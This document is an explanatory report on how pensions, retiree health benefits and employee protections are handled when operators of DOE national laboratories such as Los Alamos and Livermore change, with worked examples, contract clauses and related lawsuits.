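Two packages with the same average value can be worth very different amounts to employees of different ages. Suppose a laboratory has two employees, aged 30 and 58, who both earn $100,000. One more year of work adds 2.5 per cent of pay, or $2,500 a year, to the pension each will receive from age 60. Assume that each $1 of annual pension costs $15 at age 60, so the pension earned this year costs $37,500 at that age. Assume also that investments earn 3 per cent a year above inflation, and ignore future pay rises.

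The employer would need to set aside about $35,300 today for the 58-year-old, because the money has only two years to grow. For the 30-year-old it would need about $15,400. The average is roughly $25,400.

Suppose the successor replaces the pension with a 401(k) and pays $25,400 into each account. The average value is unchanged, so a study of these two employees would give both plans the same score. But the 30-year-old gains about $10,000 for the year, and the 58-year-old loses about the same amount.

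The actual 401(k) contributions at Los Alamos were much smaller than in this example. In TCP2, the 30-year-old with 5 years of service would have received $9,500, and the 58-year-old with 25 years would have received $11,500. On these assumptions, the pension was worth about $6,000 more than the 401(k) contributions for the younger employee and about $24,000 more for the older one.

The younger employee might still have preferred TCP2. If that person left Los Alamos at 35, the 401(k) would keep growing with the market, whereas TCP1 would raise the average pay used to calculate the pension by no more than 2 per cent a year. If inflation were higher than that, the pension would lose real value for 25 years before the first payment. Giving employees a choice of package reduces this problem, because those who expect to leave can choose differently from those who expect to stay.

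### New hires

People who join after a changeover have no previous package for the successor to match. DOE's 2013 and 2017 model clauses treat them as a separate class, with retirement and medical plans that are competitive in the industry from which the operator recruits. At Los Alamos, new hires from June 1, 2006 could join only TCP2. They could not choose a defined-benefit pension, even if a colleague hired a few weeks earlier for the same job and salary could.

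In April 2006, DOE tried to extend this division to all its contractors. It announced that it would reimburse only market-based benefits for new employees, with defined-contribution plans in place of traditional pensions. It suspended the policy in June after objections from Congress and others, and a year later decided not to revive it.

GAO found that DOE wrote the 105 per cent limit for new employees into individual contracts, 14 of them between 2005 and early 2008. NNSA's sites and DOE's cleanup sites generally created separate plans for new hires, usually without a defined-benefit pension. Laboratories under DOE's Office of Science mostly kept one set of benefits for all employees, because those benefits were already close to the limit.

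DOE expected the change to have little effect on its costs for 20 to 30 years, since most new employees were at the start of their careers. The workforce changes sooner. If 5 per cent of the remaining original staff leave each year, about 60 per cent are left after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty.

An employee who leaves can also lose access to the older package. Under Los Alamos National Security's plan, employees in TCP1 who resigned and later returned generally could not earn any more pension in it. Those who lost their jobs in a workforce reduction could rejoin if they came back within three years.

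Employees hired since the last changeover also count as incumbents at the next one, but the successor has to match only the benefits they already have. A scientist who joined Los Alamos in 2010 could expect Triad to offer something comparable to TCP2 in 2018, but had no claim to the university's old pension.

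## How pensions move and who pays for them

When a laboratory with a defined-benefit pension changes operator, the plan usually needs a new sponsor, the employer legally responsible for maintaining it. DOE still pays for the plan, because it reimburses pension contributions as a contract cost whichever company holds the contract.

### The sponsor and the payer

A pension plan's sponsor sets its rules, oversees its investments and keeps it within federal pension law. When Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS) took over Livermore, a company committee chose the investment managers for its new plan, according to a laboratory notice that a staff blog reposted as *UC transfers UCRP assets to LLNS pension plan* (2008).

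Suppose the operator must pay $30 million into a pension plan's trust fund this year. DOE reimburses the operator for that payment. If the fund's investments then fall and the next year's required payment is $50 million, DOE's cost rises by $20 million. The operator's owners lose nothing as long as the payment is allowable under the contract.

The University of California's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 27.3.1* (2007) applied this distinction to Los Alamos. The university sponsored UCRP but concluded that DOE had ultimate legal responsibility for the pensions of the university's former Los Alamos staff. The university had an interest in this conclusion because it could then record a debt owed by DOE in its accounts alongside the pension costs. But DOE's audited accounts for 2006 supported the conclusion by describing the department as "ultimately responsible" for its contractors' plans.

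The Department of Energy's (DOE's) pension obligation depends on money from Congress. If no funds were available when a payment fell due, the Los Alamos contract required DOE only to make its best efforts to obtain them. Under DOE's May 2025 model clause, an operator whose pension plan also covers staff elsewhere must make up any shortfall caused by events unrelated to its DOE contracts.

### What can happen to a plan at a changeover

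The simplest case is a separate plan, which covers only the workers at one DOE site. The successor replaces the outgoing operator as sponsor, and the fund and its members stay together. This happened at Los Alamos in 2018. The plan continued under a new name and sponsor, so Triad National Security's *2021 Form 5500 Triad Defined Benefit Pension Plan*, a federal filing, gives its effective date as June 1, 2006, the day Triad's predecessor took charge.

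A commingled plan also covers the operator's other employees, so a successor cannot simply take it over. The *Actuarial Valuation Report as of July 1, 2007* (2007) by Segal, the university's pension actuary, counted 118,885 working members of UCRP, of whom about 7,300 were at Livermore. The rest mostly worked at the university's campuses and hospitals. A new operator at Livermore had no reason to take on their pensions, so the university and DOE had to separate the laboratory's share of the plan.

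The outgoing operator can also keep retirees' pensions, with DOE covering any shortfall. The university did this at both laboratories and transferred the pensions of many current workers to the new operators' plans. If a successor had offered no pension plan, the university would have kept everyone's earned pensions, and DOE would have covered shortfalls caused by economic conditions outside the university's control.

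DOE's 1996 order on contractor benefits also allowed paying an insurer to guarantee the pensions. This removes the investment risk but requires DOE to pay the full price at once.

### Counting the laboratory's share

The university's Los Alamos contract set out the pension rules in clause H.008, which the University of California reproduced in its memo. The clause required a separate account of the assets that belonged to each laboratory, updated every year:

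**Closing assets = opening assets + contributions + investment income − benefits − expenses**

A hypothetical laboratory's share of a commingled plan is $950 million at the start of the year. The employer and employees contribute $10 million, and investments earn $95 million. The plan pays $50 million in pensions and $5 million in expenses. The share at the end of the year is 950 + 10 + 95 − 50 − 5, or $1,000 million.

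This account was a bookkeeping record, not a separate fund. The university invested all of UCRP's money together and credited each laboratory with the return on the whole plan. A laboratory's share still depended on its own past contributions and pension payments.

The University of California's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 25.1* (2007), updated in 2008, includes Livermore's accounts. In the year to June 2007, Livermore's share rose from $4,842 million to $5,527 million. Investments earned $900 million, while pensions cost $210 million and expenses $4 million. Contributions were less than $0.3 million.

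DOE and the university were about to divide a fund that had grown almost entirely through investment returns. Under a policy the university adopted in 1990, employers stopped paying into UCRP whenever it had enough assets, and DOE paid at the same rate as the rest of the university. Between July 1991 and June 2007, employer contributions for Livermore totalled about $212,000. The laboratory's share paid more than $1.5 billion in benefits and still grew by about $4 billion.

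### Dividing the plan

Clause H.008 based the division on the plan's liabilities, meaning the estimated value today of the pensions it owes. Under paragraph (f), the amount that would move to the successor's plan was A − B, where A is the market value of the laboratory's assets and B is the liabilities for everyone whose pension stays with the university. That group includes retirees, surviving spouses, people on disability income and former employees who have not yet retired.

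The invented laboratory has $1,000 million in pension assets to cover liabilities of $600 million for people who stay in the old plan and $300 million for workers who transfer. The old plan keeps $600 million, and the new plan receives the remaining $400 million. The table also shows what happens if the assets are worth only $850 million.

| $ million | Plan with a surplus | Plan with a deficit |
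|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's assets (A) | 1,000 | 850 |
| Liabilities that stay (B) | 600 | 600 |
| Liabilities that transfer | 300 | 300 |
| Assets that transfer (A − B) | 400 | 250 |
| Assets as a share of liabilities, old plan | 100% | 100% |
| Assets as a share of liabilities, new plan | 133% | 83% |

The entire $100 million surplus goes to the transferring workers' new plan. A proportional division would have given that plan only $333 million in assets, because it takes on a third of the liabilities. But under the same formula, the new plan also bears any deficit in full. To protect the people who stayed in UCRP, the contract required UCRP to keep assets at least equal to the liabilities it retained.

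The number of workers who transfer also matters. If only half the workers in the surplus example moved their pensions, B would rise to $750 million. The new plan would receive $250 million to cover liabilities of $150 million, so its assets would be 167 per cent of its liabilities. The surplus would be the same size but shared among fewer people.

A surplus makes members' pensions safer and reduces the chance that the sponsor will ask them to contribute, but it does not increase anyone's pension. DOE gets the main financial benefit because it can avoid contributions until the surplus runs out.

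The formula was a starting point for negotiation. It needed approval from the tax authorities and had to comply with California law. If it proved unworkable, DOE and the university had to negotiate a result that was equally fair to both.

In Clause H.008, DOE also agreed to require any successor to permanently keep UCRP's terms for how transferred workers earned benefits, as far as the law allowed. This helps explain why DOE's contract with Los Alamos National Security specifically required the company to use UCRP's age factors.

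### The transfers from Los Alamos and Livermore

About 6,600 former university employees moved their earned pensions to the new Los Alamos plan, according to Segal. Los Alamos National Security's *Summary Annual Report for LANS Defined Benefit Pension Plan* lists 6,519 participants and $1,399.9 million in assets at the end of 2006, seven months after the changeover. At that point, UCRP still owed the plan the entire sum.

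The contract gave the university up to 36 months to move the pension assets, but required it to send them fast enough to pay the pensions of transferred workers who retired in the meantime. The university completed the transfer by June 2007.

At Livermore, 3,943 members transferred. The University of California's agreement with DOE calculated the new plan's share as of September 30, 2007, the last day of the university's contract:

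| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Livermore's assets (A) | 5,600.7 |
| Liabilities that stayed in UCRP (B) | 3,780.3 |
| Formula result (A − B) | 1,820.4 |
| Reserve kept in UCRP | 140.0 |
| Amount due to the new plan | 1,680.4 |

The university's actuaries valued the transferred pensions at about $1.2 billion, so the new plan was due to receive about 144 per cent of what it needed to cover them. *UC transfers UCRP assets to LLNS pension plan* gave staff a higher figure, 166 per cent, because it put the liabilities at just over $1 billion. The university's actuaries had warned that the new plan's estimate of the liabilities would almost certainly differ from theirs, because its actuary would use different assumptions and the plan's own benefit terms.

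Part of the surplus was due to the valuation date. The formula used market value, and September 2007 was close to the stock market's peak before the financial crisis. UCRP normally spread investment gains and losses over five years when it assessed its finances. On that basis, Livermore's assets were worth $5,080.6 million, and the formula would have produced about $1,300 million.

The workers' choices also increased the surplus. Of Livermore's 6,602 working members, 2,695 did not transfer their pensions. After taking these choices into account, the actuaries reduced their estimate of total liabilities by $192 million, probably because people who stopped earning a UCRP pension would no longer have it calculated on future pay rises. Because this saving reduced B, the formula passed it on to the new plan, which the workers who left their pensions behind had not joined.

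The university transferred the money in April 2008, mostly as securities. By then, investment losses had reduced the new plan's share, and Segal's *Actuarial Valuation Report as of July 1, 2008* (2008) recorded a final transfer of $1,567.2 million. The laboratory's announced figure of "more than $1.6 billion" was correct for September 2007 but slightly higher than the amount transferred. The equivalent transfer for Los Alamos was $1,444.5 million.

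Under the agreement, the company would return the assets and the remaining pension obligations to UCRP, as far as the law allowed, if the tax authorities refused to approve the new plan or the transfer, or if a court ordered the transfer reversed.

### Paying for a shortfall

The Livermore agreement closely followed the Los Alamos one, except for the reserve. *Redirection of Pension Funds* (2008), a blog post that quotes a January 2008 paper for the university's governing board, put the planned reserve at $75 million. DOE and the university raised it to $140 million as markets fell, because they expected the retirees' part of the plan to need contributions the following year.

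The reserve also protected jobs at the laboratory. Without it, DOE would have required the new operator to pay those contributions from Livermore's operating funds. According to the laboratory's notice, this would have severely affected its programmes and led to deeper staff cuts. DOE's promise to cover a shortfall therefore does not guarantee the laboratory extra money, because pension payments can come out of the same budget as research and salaries.

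The reserve was soon needed. By July 2008, the assets for the Livermore pensions that stayed in UCRP covered only 90.4 per cent of liabilities, a shortfall of about $353 million. Segal put the equivalent figure for Los Alamos at 102.1 per cent. Nine months earlier, the university had kept enough to cover every retained Livermore pension, so full funding on the day of a split offers little protection against a market fall.

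Under the Livermore agreement, DOE normally covers such a shortfall in seven annual payments with interest. At the plan's assumed return of 7.5 per cent, a $353 million shortfall would cost between $60 million and $70 million a year. If markets recover and the shortfall disappears, the remaining payments stop. If the fund runs low, a different rule can require a larger payment to keep at least three years' worth of benefits and expenses in the fund.

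DOE pays the university within eight months of the end of the plan year, and the university then pays the money into the pension plan. The university does not have to contribute until it receives DOE's payment. If DOE paid late, the university would not have to cover the gap from its own budget, but the plan would receive the money late.

### Livermore's plan in 2024

In 2008, the chairman of Livermore's benefits committee said that with reasonable investment returns, "contributions may not be required for decades", but the plan needed them sooner. LLNS reported employer contributions of $105 million for 2024 on the Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2024). Employees paid another $17.6 million.

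| Livermore pension plan | At the transfer | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members still working | 3,907 | 1,127 at the end of the year |
| Liabilities | Just over $1 billion | $4.4 billion on January 1 |
| Assets as a share of liabilities | 166% | 93% on January 1 |

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the rules for valuing a plan changed between the two dates. The 93 per cent figure also uses a smoothed value for the assets. Their market value of $3.9 billion covered about 89 per cent of the liabilities. The original surplus had gone on either measure.

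Liabilities grew even though the plan had fewer members. Those who kept working gained years of service and higher pay, and the pensions they had already earned came closer to payment. The 166 per cent figure was based only on pensions earned by 2007, not on those the same workers would earn later.

Federal funding rules required a $154 million contribution to the plan for 2024. The plan had enough credits to cover this, with about $199 million from earlier payments above the minimum. The company used some of these credits and contributed more cash than required. Under DOE's 2025 model clause, an operator must use up such credits before DOE automatically reimburses a contribution, and the operator needs approval for anything above the legal minimum. These rules lower DOE's short-term costs but can leave a larger bill if investments later perform badly.

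### DOE policy from 2006 to 2025

Pressure from Congress helped stop DOE's 2006 attempt to end reimbursement of traditional pensions for new employees. The House version of DOE's budget bill banned spending money to carry it out. In June 2007, the House Appropriations Committee proposed the ban again and complained that DOE had not justified such a sweeping change. DOE then dropped the general policy but could still impose similar terms in individual contracts.

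The Department of Energy (DOE) made a broader commitment to incumbent employees in its 2015 *Secretarial Policy Statement on Contractor Defined Benefit Pension Plans*. The policy covered every future competition at a site where DOE had required the outgoing operator to sponsor a defined-benefit plan. The successor would have to maintain that plan, or a comparable one if maintaining it was not practicable, and let incumbent employees stay in it.

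The statement said these plans had become identified with the site rather than with a particular contractor. A worker at such a site could change employers several times and stay in one pension plan, avoiding the loss that comes from splitting a career between two pensions.

The statement let each operator decide whether new employees could join the pension plans, and it allowed changes to those plans. Operators were asked to consider how a change would affect people close to retirement, but the statement did not prohibit cuts. A successor could therefore keep the plan open to incumbents while reducing the pension they would earn for future service.

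The May 2025 clause turned much of this policy into standard contract terms. The successor becomes the sponsor of the existing plans and cannot end one without asking DOE for approval at least 60 days in advance. If a plan ends, the operator must return any surplus to DOE after covering all pensions and taxes.

The clause also addresses the investment risk that affected Livermore's transfer. When an operator notifies the tax authorities that it is splitting or ending a plan, it must move the affected assets into low-risk investments that match the pensions owed and keep them there until a new trustee or an insurance company takes over. A similar rule would probably have prevented much of the new Livermore plan's loss between September 2007 and April 2008, though it would also have prevented most of any gain if markets had risen.

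### Excess assets under the 2026 order

On August 5, 2026, DOE replaced its general order on contractor benefits with Order 350.1A. The Department of Energy's *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026) requires four safeguards in any contract that gives DOE a continuing pension obligation:

- The operator must account separately for assets and liabilities that come from DOE work.
- DOE must recover excess assets when the contract or the plan ends.
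- DOE must limit its annual reimbursement of contributions.
- The contracting officer must approve any change to the plan.

The 2026 order's rule on excess assets could conflict with the way DOE divided the Livermore plan. Clause H.008 sent a surplus to DOE if the laboratory closed, but to the new plan if another operator took over. The order requires repayment to DOE when a contract ends and makes no exception for a change of operator. Read literally, if it had applied in 2007, DOE could have claimed Livermore's surplus, about $656 million based on the university's estimate of the liabilities.

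A narrower reading is more plausible when the plan continues. The order does not define excess assets, and the 2025 clause requires repayment only after a plan has ended and paid for all its pensions. DOE would also gain little in the long run by taking money out of a continuing plan, because it would have to reimburse larger contributions later. But DOE could use the money in the meantime, so a future contract should state which reading applies.

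The order leaves most other pension questions to individual contracts. It does not require a successor to sponsor the existing plan, and it gives no formula for splitting a commingled plan. It refers to a limit on annual reimbursements "as specified herein" but sets no figure. Contracting officers negotiate the pension terms and any settlement when a plan changes or ends, with advice from DOE's lawyers and senior procurement official.

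The order is stricter about plan changes than the 2025 clause, which requires approval only for changes that increase DOE's long-term liabilities. A successor that wanted to reduce future pensions would need approval under the order but not under the clause. Existing contracts do not change automatically, so the terms an operator must follow depend on whether DOE has amended its contract.

### Are site-linked pensions worth the cost?

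The main objection to these pensions is that they are expensive and DOE cannot predict their cost. Livermore's plan members earned pension benefits worth about $140 million in 2024, according to the Department of Labor filing. That is roughly $108,000 for each of the 1,297 members who were working at the start of the year. The figure is high partly because these employees had served for many years, and their pensions grow fastest near the end of their careers. By contrast, an employer that contributes to a 401(k) pays a known share of salary and owes nothing more if markets fall.

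Dropping the pension at the next changeover could save DOE only the cost of pension benefits that workers had not yet earned. DOE would still have to fund the benefits already earned. About $2.8 billion of the plan's $4.4 billion in liabilities at the start of 2024 was for people who had already retired or left, and most of the rest was for service that current workers had already completed. A policy limited to new hires would take even longer to reduce costs.

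The Department of Energy (DOE) replies that the pensions help it keep people it cannot easily replace. In a 2015 statement, it argued that much of the work at its sites requires highly specialised knowledge and long on-the-job training. Workers who expected to lose pension rights at every change of operator would have a reason to leave or retire each time DOE held a competition. DOE would then have to pay to recruit and train replacements, and would lose some knowledge.

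This argument is reasonable, but the statement does not estimate how many workers stay because of their pensions. The choices at Livermore suggest that the effect varies. About 59 per cent of working members moved their pensions to the new plan and 41 per cent did not, even though the new plan was meant to be substantially equivalent to the old one. Those who did not transfer included people with too little service to have earned a UCRP pension and others who preferred the 401(k) package.

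The case for keeping the pension is strongest for experienced workers in their fifties, who have the most to lose from a break in service and whose skills may take years to replace. It is much weaker for a young scientist with a 401(k), who can take it to another employer. As older members retire, a smaller share of the workforce has a pension as a reason to stay. At Livermore, fewer than a third of those who joined the new plan as working members in 2007 could still have been working there at the end of 2024.

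## Retiree health benefits and which promises can be enforced

Retiree health benefits, the health insurance an employer provides or subsidises after retirement, are less secure than a pension. An operator usually cannot take away a pension a worker has earned, but it can often change or cancel health cover, even for people who have already retired.

### How the two benefits are funded

GAO explained in 2004 that, under ERISA, a private operator's employees have a right to the pension they have earned once they have worked long enough to qualify, and the operator must set money aside for it each year. ERISA does not cover the University of California's plan, but state law gives its members similar protection. The California Court of Appeal's *Moen v. Regents of the Univ. of Cal.* (2018) cites rulings that a public employee's pension becomes a contractual right when the employee accepts the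 job.

No equivalent law requires an operator to save for retiree health benefits, so DOE's contractors generally pay for them year by year. Even after a worker retires, the operator can raise premiums, limit coverage or end it.

Suppose a retiree receives a $24,000 pension and a $6,000 health insurance subsidy each year. If the operator stops contributing to both plans, the pension fund still holds money to pay the pension, but the subsidy stops immediately.

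In September 2003, the retiree health benefits that DOE's contractors had promised exceeded the assets set aside for them by $9.7 billion. The pension shortfall was $3.7 billion. Four years earlier, the pension plans had a surplus of $8.2 billion, but retiree health benefits were already $4.6 billion short. Poor investment returns helped turn the pension surplus into a deficit. The health shortfall grew mainly because workers earned benefits faster than the contractors paid them out.

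GAO found that, at the sites it could compare, retiree health benefits were worth over 44 per cent more than those of competing employers, although total benefits were about average. Retiree health benefits would therefore have been an obvious first cut for an operator that needed to reduce its package.

### The five-year rule

Under its May 2025 model clause, the Department of Energy (DOE) reimburses retiree health costs only for people who worked continuously for at least five years under a DOE cost-reimbursement contract immediately before retiring. An operator's own plan can require longer service.

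A long career does not satisfy the rule if it has a gap near the end. Someone who spends 27 years at a laboratory, two at a private company and then three more at the laboratory has 30 years of DOE service but only three continuous years before retirement. DOE would not reimburse the contractor for that person's health coverage, and a company formed to run one laboratory has little other money to pay for it.

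The wording is unclear about what happens when a contract changes hands, because it refers to service under "a" contract. Taken literally, this would restart everyone's service from zero when the new contract began. The Department of Energy (DOE) probably does not intend this, since the same clause requires the successor to carry over service credit. A DOE contract in Idaho avoids the problem by referring to "contract(s)".

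The 2025 clause also bars an operator from charging DOE for a reserve to cover future retirees' health costs, unless federal or state law requires advance funding. This keeps DOE's current costs down but makes retirees depend on money from Congress every year. DOE officials told GAO that payments for sites that had closed or were about to close might continue until 2075.

A successor takes over the retiree health plan or sponsors a comparable one, but the 2025 clause gives that plan less protection than it gives a pension plan. The clause does not require an operator to ask DOE before ending the health plan. Only changes that increase DOE's long-term liabilities need approval, so an operator might need permission to improve coverage but not to reduce it. The stricter Idaho contract forbids the operator from ending any benefit plan without the contracting officer's written approval.

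### Promises to DOE and promises to workers

A retiree in Idaho might not be able to sue if the operator ignored that requirement, because the operator made the promise to DOE. The law sometimes lets people enforce a contract that others made for their benefit, but DOE tries to prevent this in its contracts.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause H.41* says the contract is for the exclusive benefit of the parties and gives no "right of action" to past, present or future employees. Fermilab's *Clause H.40* has the same wording. The Department of Energy also uses a standard clause with this title elsewhere, as listed in the contents of its *Special Contract Requirements* for the national oil reserve.

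If a successor breaks the hiring or pay terms, the contracting officer is best placed to act. The officer can tell the company to comply and can refuse to reimburse costs the contract does not allow. DOE officials can also take the failure into account when they set an award fee or consider an extension. But DOE may care less about one missing job offer than the person who needed it does. If the site is running well, DOE might decide the dispute is not worth pursuing.

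The clause does not limit rights under federal statutes such as ERISA and the law against age discrimination. It concerns only rights that would come from the management contract, so an employee can still rely on an employment contract with the successor.

| What goes wrong | What DOE can do | What the worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The successor makes no offer to an eligible employee | Enforce the management contract | Complain to DOE, or sue if the reason was unlawful, such as age |
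| The successor offers less base pay than the management contract requires | Enforce the management contract | Complain to DOE or refuse the offer |
| The successor pays less than the offer the worker accepted | Act if this also breaks the management contract | Sue for breach of the employment contract |
| A private operator's pension plan does not pay an earned pension | Enforce the management contract | Sue under ERISA |
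| The successor cancels retiree health cover | Object if the management contract protects the plan | Sue only if the plan or another promise gives a right to the cover |

If the management contract guarantees equivalent base pay for a year, an employee is therefore safer with both the salary and the guarantee written into the offer letter. A union may also be able to enforce its agreement if the successor has taken it over, since the union is a party to it.

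### The Livermore retirees' case

The most important dispute over retiree health benefits at a contract changeover began after LLNS took over Livermore from the University of California in 2007. LLNS's federal contract required it to take responsibility for existing retirees' health benefits. On January 1, 2008, the university ended their coverage, and they moved to LLNS's plan.

Four retirees, including Joe Requa, sued the university's governing board, the Regents, in August 2010. They had worked at Livermore for decades and retired between 1996 and 2006. According to the first appeal ruling, *Requa v. Regents of University of California* (Jones, 2012), they said their new coverage was worse and cost more. They had also lost their place in an insurance pool with the university's working staff, and they expected costs to rise faster in a smaller pool of older, sicker people.

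The retirees argued that the university had promised to keep them in its own health plan. The Regents had authorised health benefits for retirees in 1961, and a 1979 booklet told employees, "You may continue your University-sponsored group health plan coverage" after retirement. Because the university is a state body, the retirees could also argue that it had violated the California constitution, which protects contracts from state interference.

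The university was more cautious in its later publications. In a 1998 handbook, it said health benefits were not "accrued or vested" and could change or end. The trial court dismissed the case in 2011, partly because it found no promise in the booklets that could create a contract.

On December 31, 2012, the Court of Appeal revived most of the case. It rejected the claim that the university had made an express contract, one stated in words, but allowed the retirees to argue that the university's actions and publications had created an implied one. The California Supreme Court had recently held, in a case about Orange County, that retired public employees could gain a right to health benefits in this way. The judges had to assume that the retirees' allegations were true, so the ruling only allowed the retirees to try to prove them.

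After a trial on two preliminary questions in 2015, the judge found that the Regents had the power to make such a contract and had shown that they intended to create contractual rights. The judge also found that the booklets contained no relevant warning until the 1980s. But the court later decided that about 9,000 people could not sue as a group, because each might have read or heard something different.

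The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2018. A court can infer that employees understood a written policy their employer issued to inform them of their terms of employment, so the retirees did not each have to prove they had read a booklet. They also did not all have to show a financial loss, because losing the security of a promised benefit can be enough. Under LLNS's plan summary, the company can end the plan at any time and no benefit "will be considered to 'vest'".

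The court did not decide whether the change of health plan had substantially harmed the retirees' rights. It also did not rule on the university's argument that LLNS or the federal government had to provide the coverage anyway.

In April 2020, before the case reached a full trial, a judge approved an $84.5 million settlement for roughly 9,000 retirees, spouses and dependants. Courthouse News reported that $60 million would go towards health services that the LLNS plan excluded and $20 million towards the extra costs of the previous ten years. These two sums come to about $8,900 per person.

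The settlement also lets the retirees return to the university's health plan if LLNS ends its coverage or makes it worse. Their lawyers considered this one of the settlement's main achievements, and for someone with an expensive illness it could be worth far more than $8,900. The promise comes from the university and does not depend on DOE's willingness to enforce a contract with LLNS.

No court decided whether the retirees had a permanent right to the university's health benefits, and the university continued to deny it. Another group would have to prove its own case. That would be harder for people who joined after the university began to include clear warnings, and for people who retire from a private operator. A private company is not bound by the constitutional rule that the Livermore retirees used against the university, and its plan may expressly allow the company to end the benefit.

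### The laid-off workers' case

Workers can also enforce promises the successor made to them about their jobs. In 2008, the year after it took over, LLNS laid off several hundred permanent employees. In February 2009, a law firm said it would file age discrimination complaints with a state agency for 100 of them (Bohan, 2009, *Lawrence Livermore lab faces age discrimination lawsuits*).

The resulting lawsuit, *Andrews v. Lawrence Livermore National Security*, grew to include 130 former employees. They claimed the company had broken their employment contracts and discriminated against older workers. The court chose five plaintiffs as test cases and held separate trials on the two claims.

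The main issue in the contract trial was a promise to dismiss employees only for "reasonable cause". The workers' lawyer argued that the company had chosen them for dismissal ahead of people with less seniority. Insurance Journal (2013) reported during the trial that the company said it no longer needed their positions. The company's lawyers also said managers had followed DOE's personnel standards.

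In May 2013, the jury found that the company had broken the promise and awarded the five workers $2,729,037 for lost wages. Individual awards ranged from $242,000 to $853,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Livermore Lab Jury Awards $2.7 Million For Wrongful Termination* (2013).

The second jury rejected the age discrimination claims that December, finding that the laboratory had not skewed the layoffs towards older employees (ExchangeMonitor, *Jury Rejects Age Discrimination Claims of Laid Off LLNL Employees*, 2014). A layoff can therefore break a contract with older workers without discriminating against them.

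Both sides appealed, but they settled in 2015 after months of mediation. ExchangeMonitor reported that the company agreed to pay $37.25 million in contract damages to resolve 129 of the 130 claims. That averages about $289,000 per claim, a little over half the average award in the test cases.

Because of the settlement, no appeal court ruled on whether the first jury was right. The verdict is still evidence that a successor can face expensive claims from its own employees, even if DOE does not object to a layoff. It is less helpful to someone who never received a job offer, because that person has no employment contract with the successor.

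### Retiring one day before or after a changeover

Suppose two Livermore employees had nearly identical careers and were both 62 with 30 years of service. One retired from the university on September 30, 2007, the last day of its contract. The other joined LLNS on October 1, chose the pension package (TCP1) and retired on October 2. Both qualified for retiree health benefits.

| | Retired September 30 | Retired October 2 |
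|---|---|---|
| Pension comes from | The university's plan | LLNS's plan |
| Main legal protection for the earned pension | California contract law | ERISA |
| Health cover from January 2008 | LLNS's plan | LLNS's plan |
| Right to return to the university's health plan under the 2020 settlement | Probably yes | Probably no |

Both people have a secure right to the pension they earned, although different plans pay it. Neither stayed in the university's health plan, but the first person, by retiring a day earlier, kept a possible claim against the university, which became valuable when the retirees settled.

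The second person had received the same booklets for 30 years and could argue that the promise had already become binding. In both its rulings, the Court of Appeal treated continued work as a way of accepting the university's offer. The university could reply that the offer was only for people who retired from its employment. A 1984 booklet, for example, required the university pension to start within four months of leaving. The Requa case did not test this argument, because all four original plaintiffs had retired before the changeover.

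The one-day difference matters much less when a successor takes over the existing plans, as DOE's 2025 clause normally requires. Both people would then stay in the same pension and health plans, and the successor could change either person's health coverage if the plan allowed it.

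## Retirement before a changeover

Employees who retire usually leave their jobs the same day, but when a laboratory changes contractors, they can start drawing a pension and continue in the same job under the new employer. At Los Alamos in 2006, an employee could retire from the University of California on the last day of its contract and return to the same office the next morning to work for the successor, Los Alamos National Security (LANS). Retirement figures can therefore overstate how much expertise a laboratory loses. They also exclude scientists who resign before they are old enough to draw a pension.

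### How to retire and keep working

An employer that pays someone's pension often stops the payments if that person comes back to work. Under the TCP1 pension plan, LANS would stop payments in any month in which a returning retiree worked 40 hours or more, except under special agreements to work fewer than 832 hours a year (LANS 2006). Employees who retired from the university in May 2006 avoided this because the university's plan paid their pensions and the new company paid their salaries.

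To combine the two, an employee had to:

- be eligible to draw a pension from the university's plan (UCRP), which generally meant being at least 50 with five years of service
- still work for the university when its contract ended, since the successor had to offer jobs only to current employees
- return the offer package by May 15, because after that date, as Los Alamos National Laboratory warned in its staff newsletter, there was no guarantee of a job
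- choose TCP2, the 401(k) package, because the company closed TCP1 to anyone who had retired from UCRP.

These retirees could expect much the same treatment as other long-serving staff. LANS (2006) usually counted university service when setting its 401(k) contributions, so someone with 30 years at the university would probably have qualified for the maximum, 11.5 per cent of pay. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Total Compensation Package 2 (TCP 2) Retiree Medical Benefits*, people who joined the company on June 1, 2006 and drew a monthly university pension also qualified for the same subsidised retiree health cover as TCP1 members.

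Employees could also join TCP2 without retiring, by leaving their pension in UCRP and drawing it later, so the number of people who turned down TCP1 does not show how many retired. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told its staff in 2007 that if they left their pension in UCRP and later took another job at the university, they could rejoin the plan and add to their old service credit. Employees who had moved their pension to the successor's plan could not bring it back.

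### The choice at 58

The age factor at 58 is 2.22 per cent, so an employee that age with 30 years of service and average pay of $120,000 has so far earned a pension of 30 × 2.22% × $120,000, or $79,920 a year. This assumes that UCRP and TCP1 give the same result, since the company had to keep UCRP's age factors, and it ignores the small deduction for Social Security.

The employee has three options:

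- **Leave.** The pension of $79,920 starts at once, and the employee can add to it by working elsewhere.
- **Transfer to TCP1.** The employee earns $120,000 but draws no pension until retirement. Meanwhile the pension grows with each year of service, and the age factor rises to 2.5 per cent at 60.
- **Retire and join TCP2.** The pension stays at $79,920 but starts at once, on top of the salary. The company also pays up to 11.5 per cent of salary, or $13,800 a year, into a 401(k).

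The table compares the two ways of staying, assuming that pay and pensions keep up with inflation and that the company adds nothing to a TCP1 member's own savings.

| | Transfer to TCP1 | Retire and join TCP2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops working at 60** | | |
| Pension received while working | $0 | $159,840 |
| Company 401(k) contributions | $0 | $27,600 |
| Annual pension afterwards | $96,000 | $79,920 |
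| **Stops working at 65** | | |
| Pension received while working | $0 | $559,440 |
| Company 401(k) contributions | $0 | $96,600 |
| Annual pension afterwards | $111,000 | $79,920 |

TCP1 is the better choice for someone who plans to stop working at 60 and lives long enough. By 60, an employee who retired before the changeover has received $187,440 in pension payments and company contributions. The TCP1 member's pension is $16,080 a year higher, so they catch up after about 12 years, at age 72. If the early retiree invests the money and earns 3 per cent a year above inflation, the TCP1 member catches up at about 75, and many people live well beyond that age.

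The result is different for someone who wants to work until 65. By that age, the early retiree is $656,040 ahead, but the TCP1 member's pension is $31,080 a year higher. The TCP1 member needs 21 years to catch up, until age 86, or until after 100 with the same investment return.

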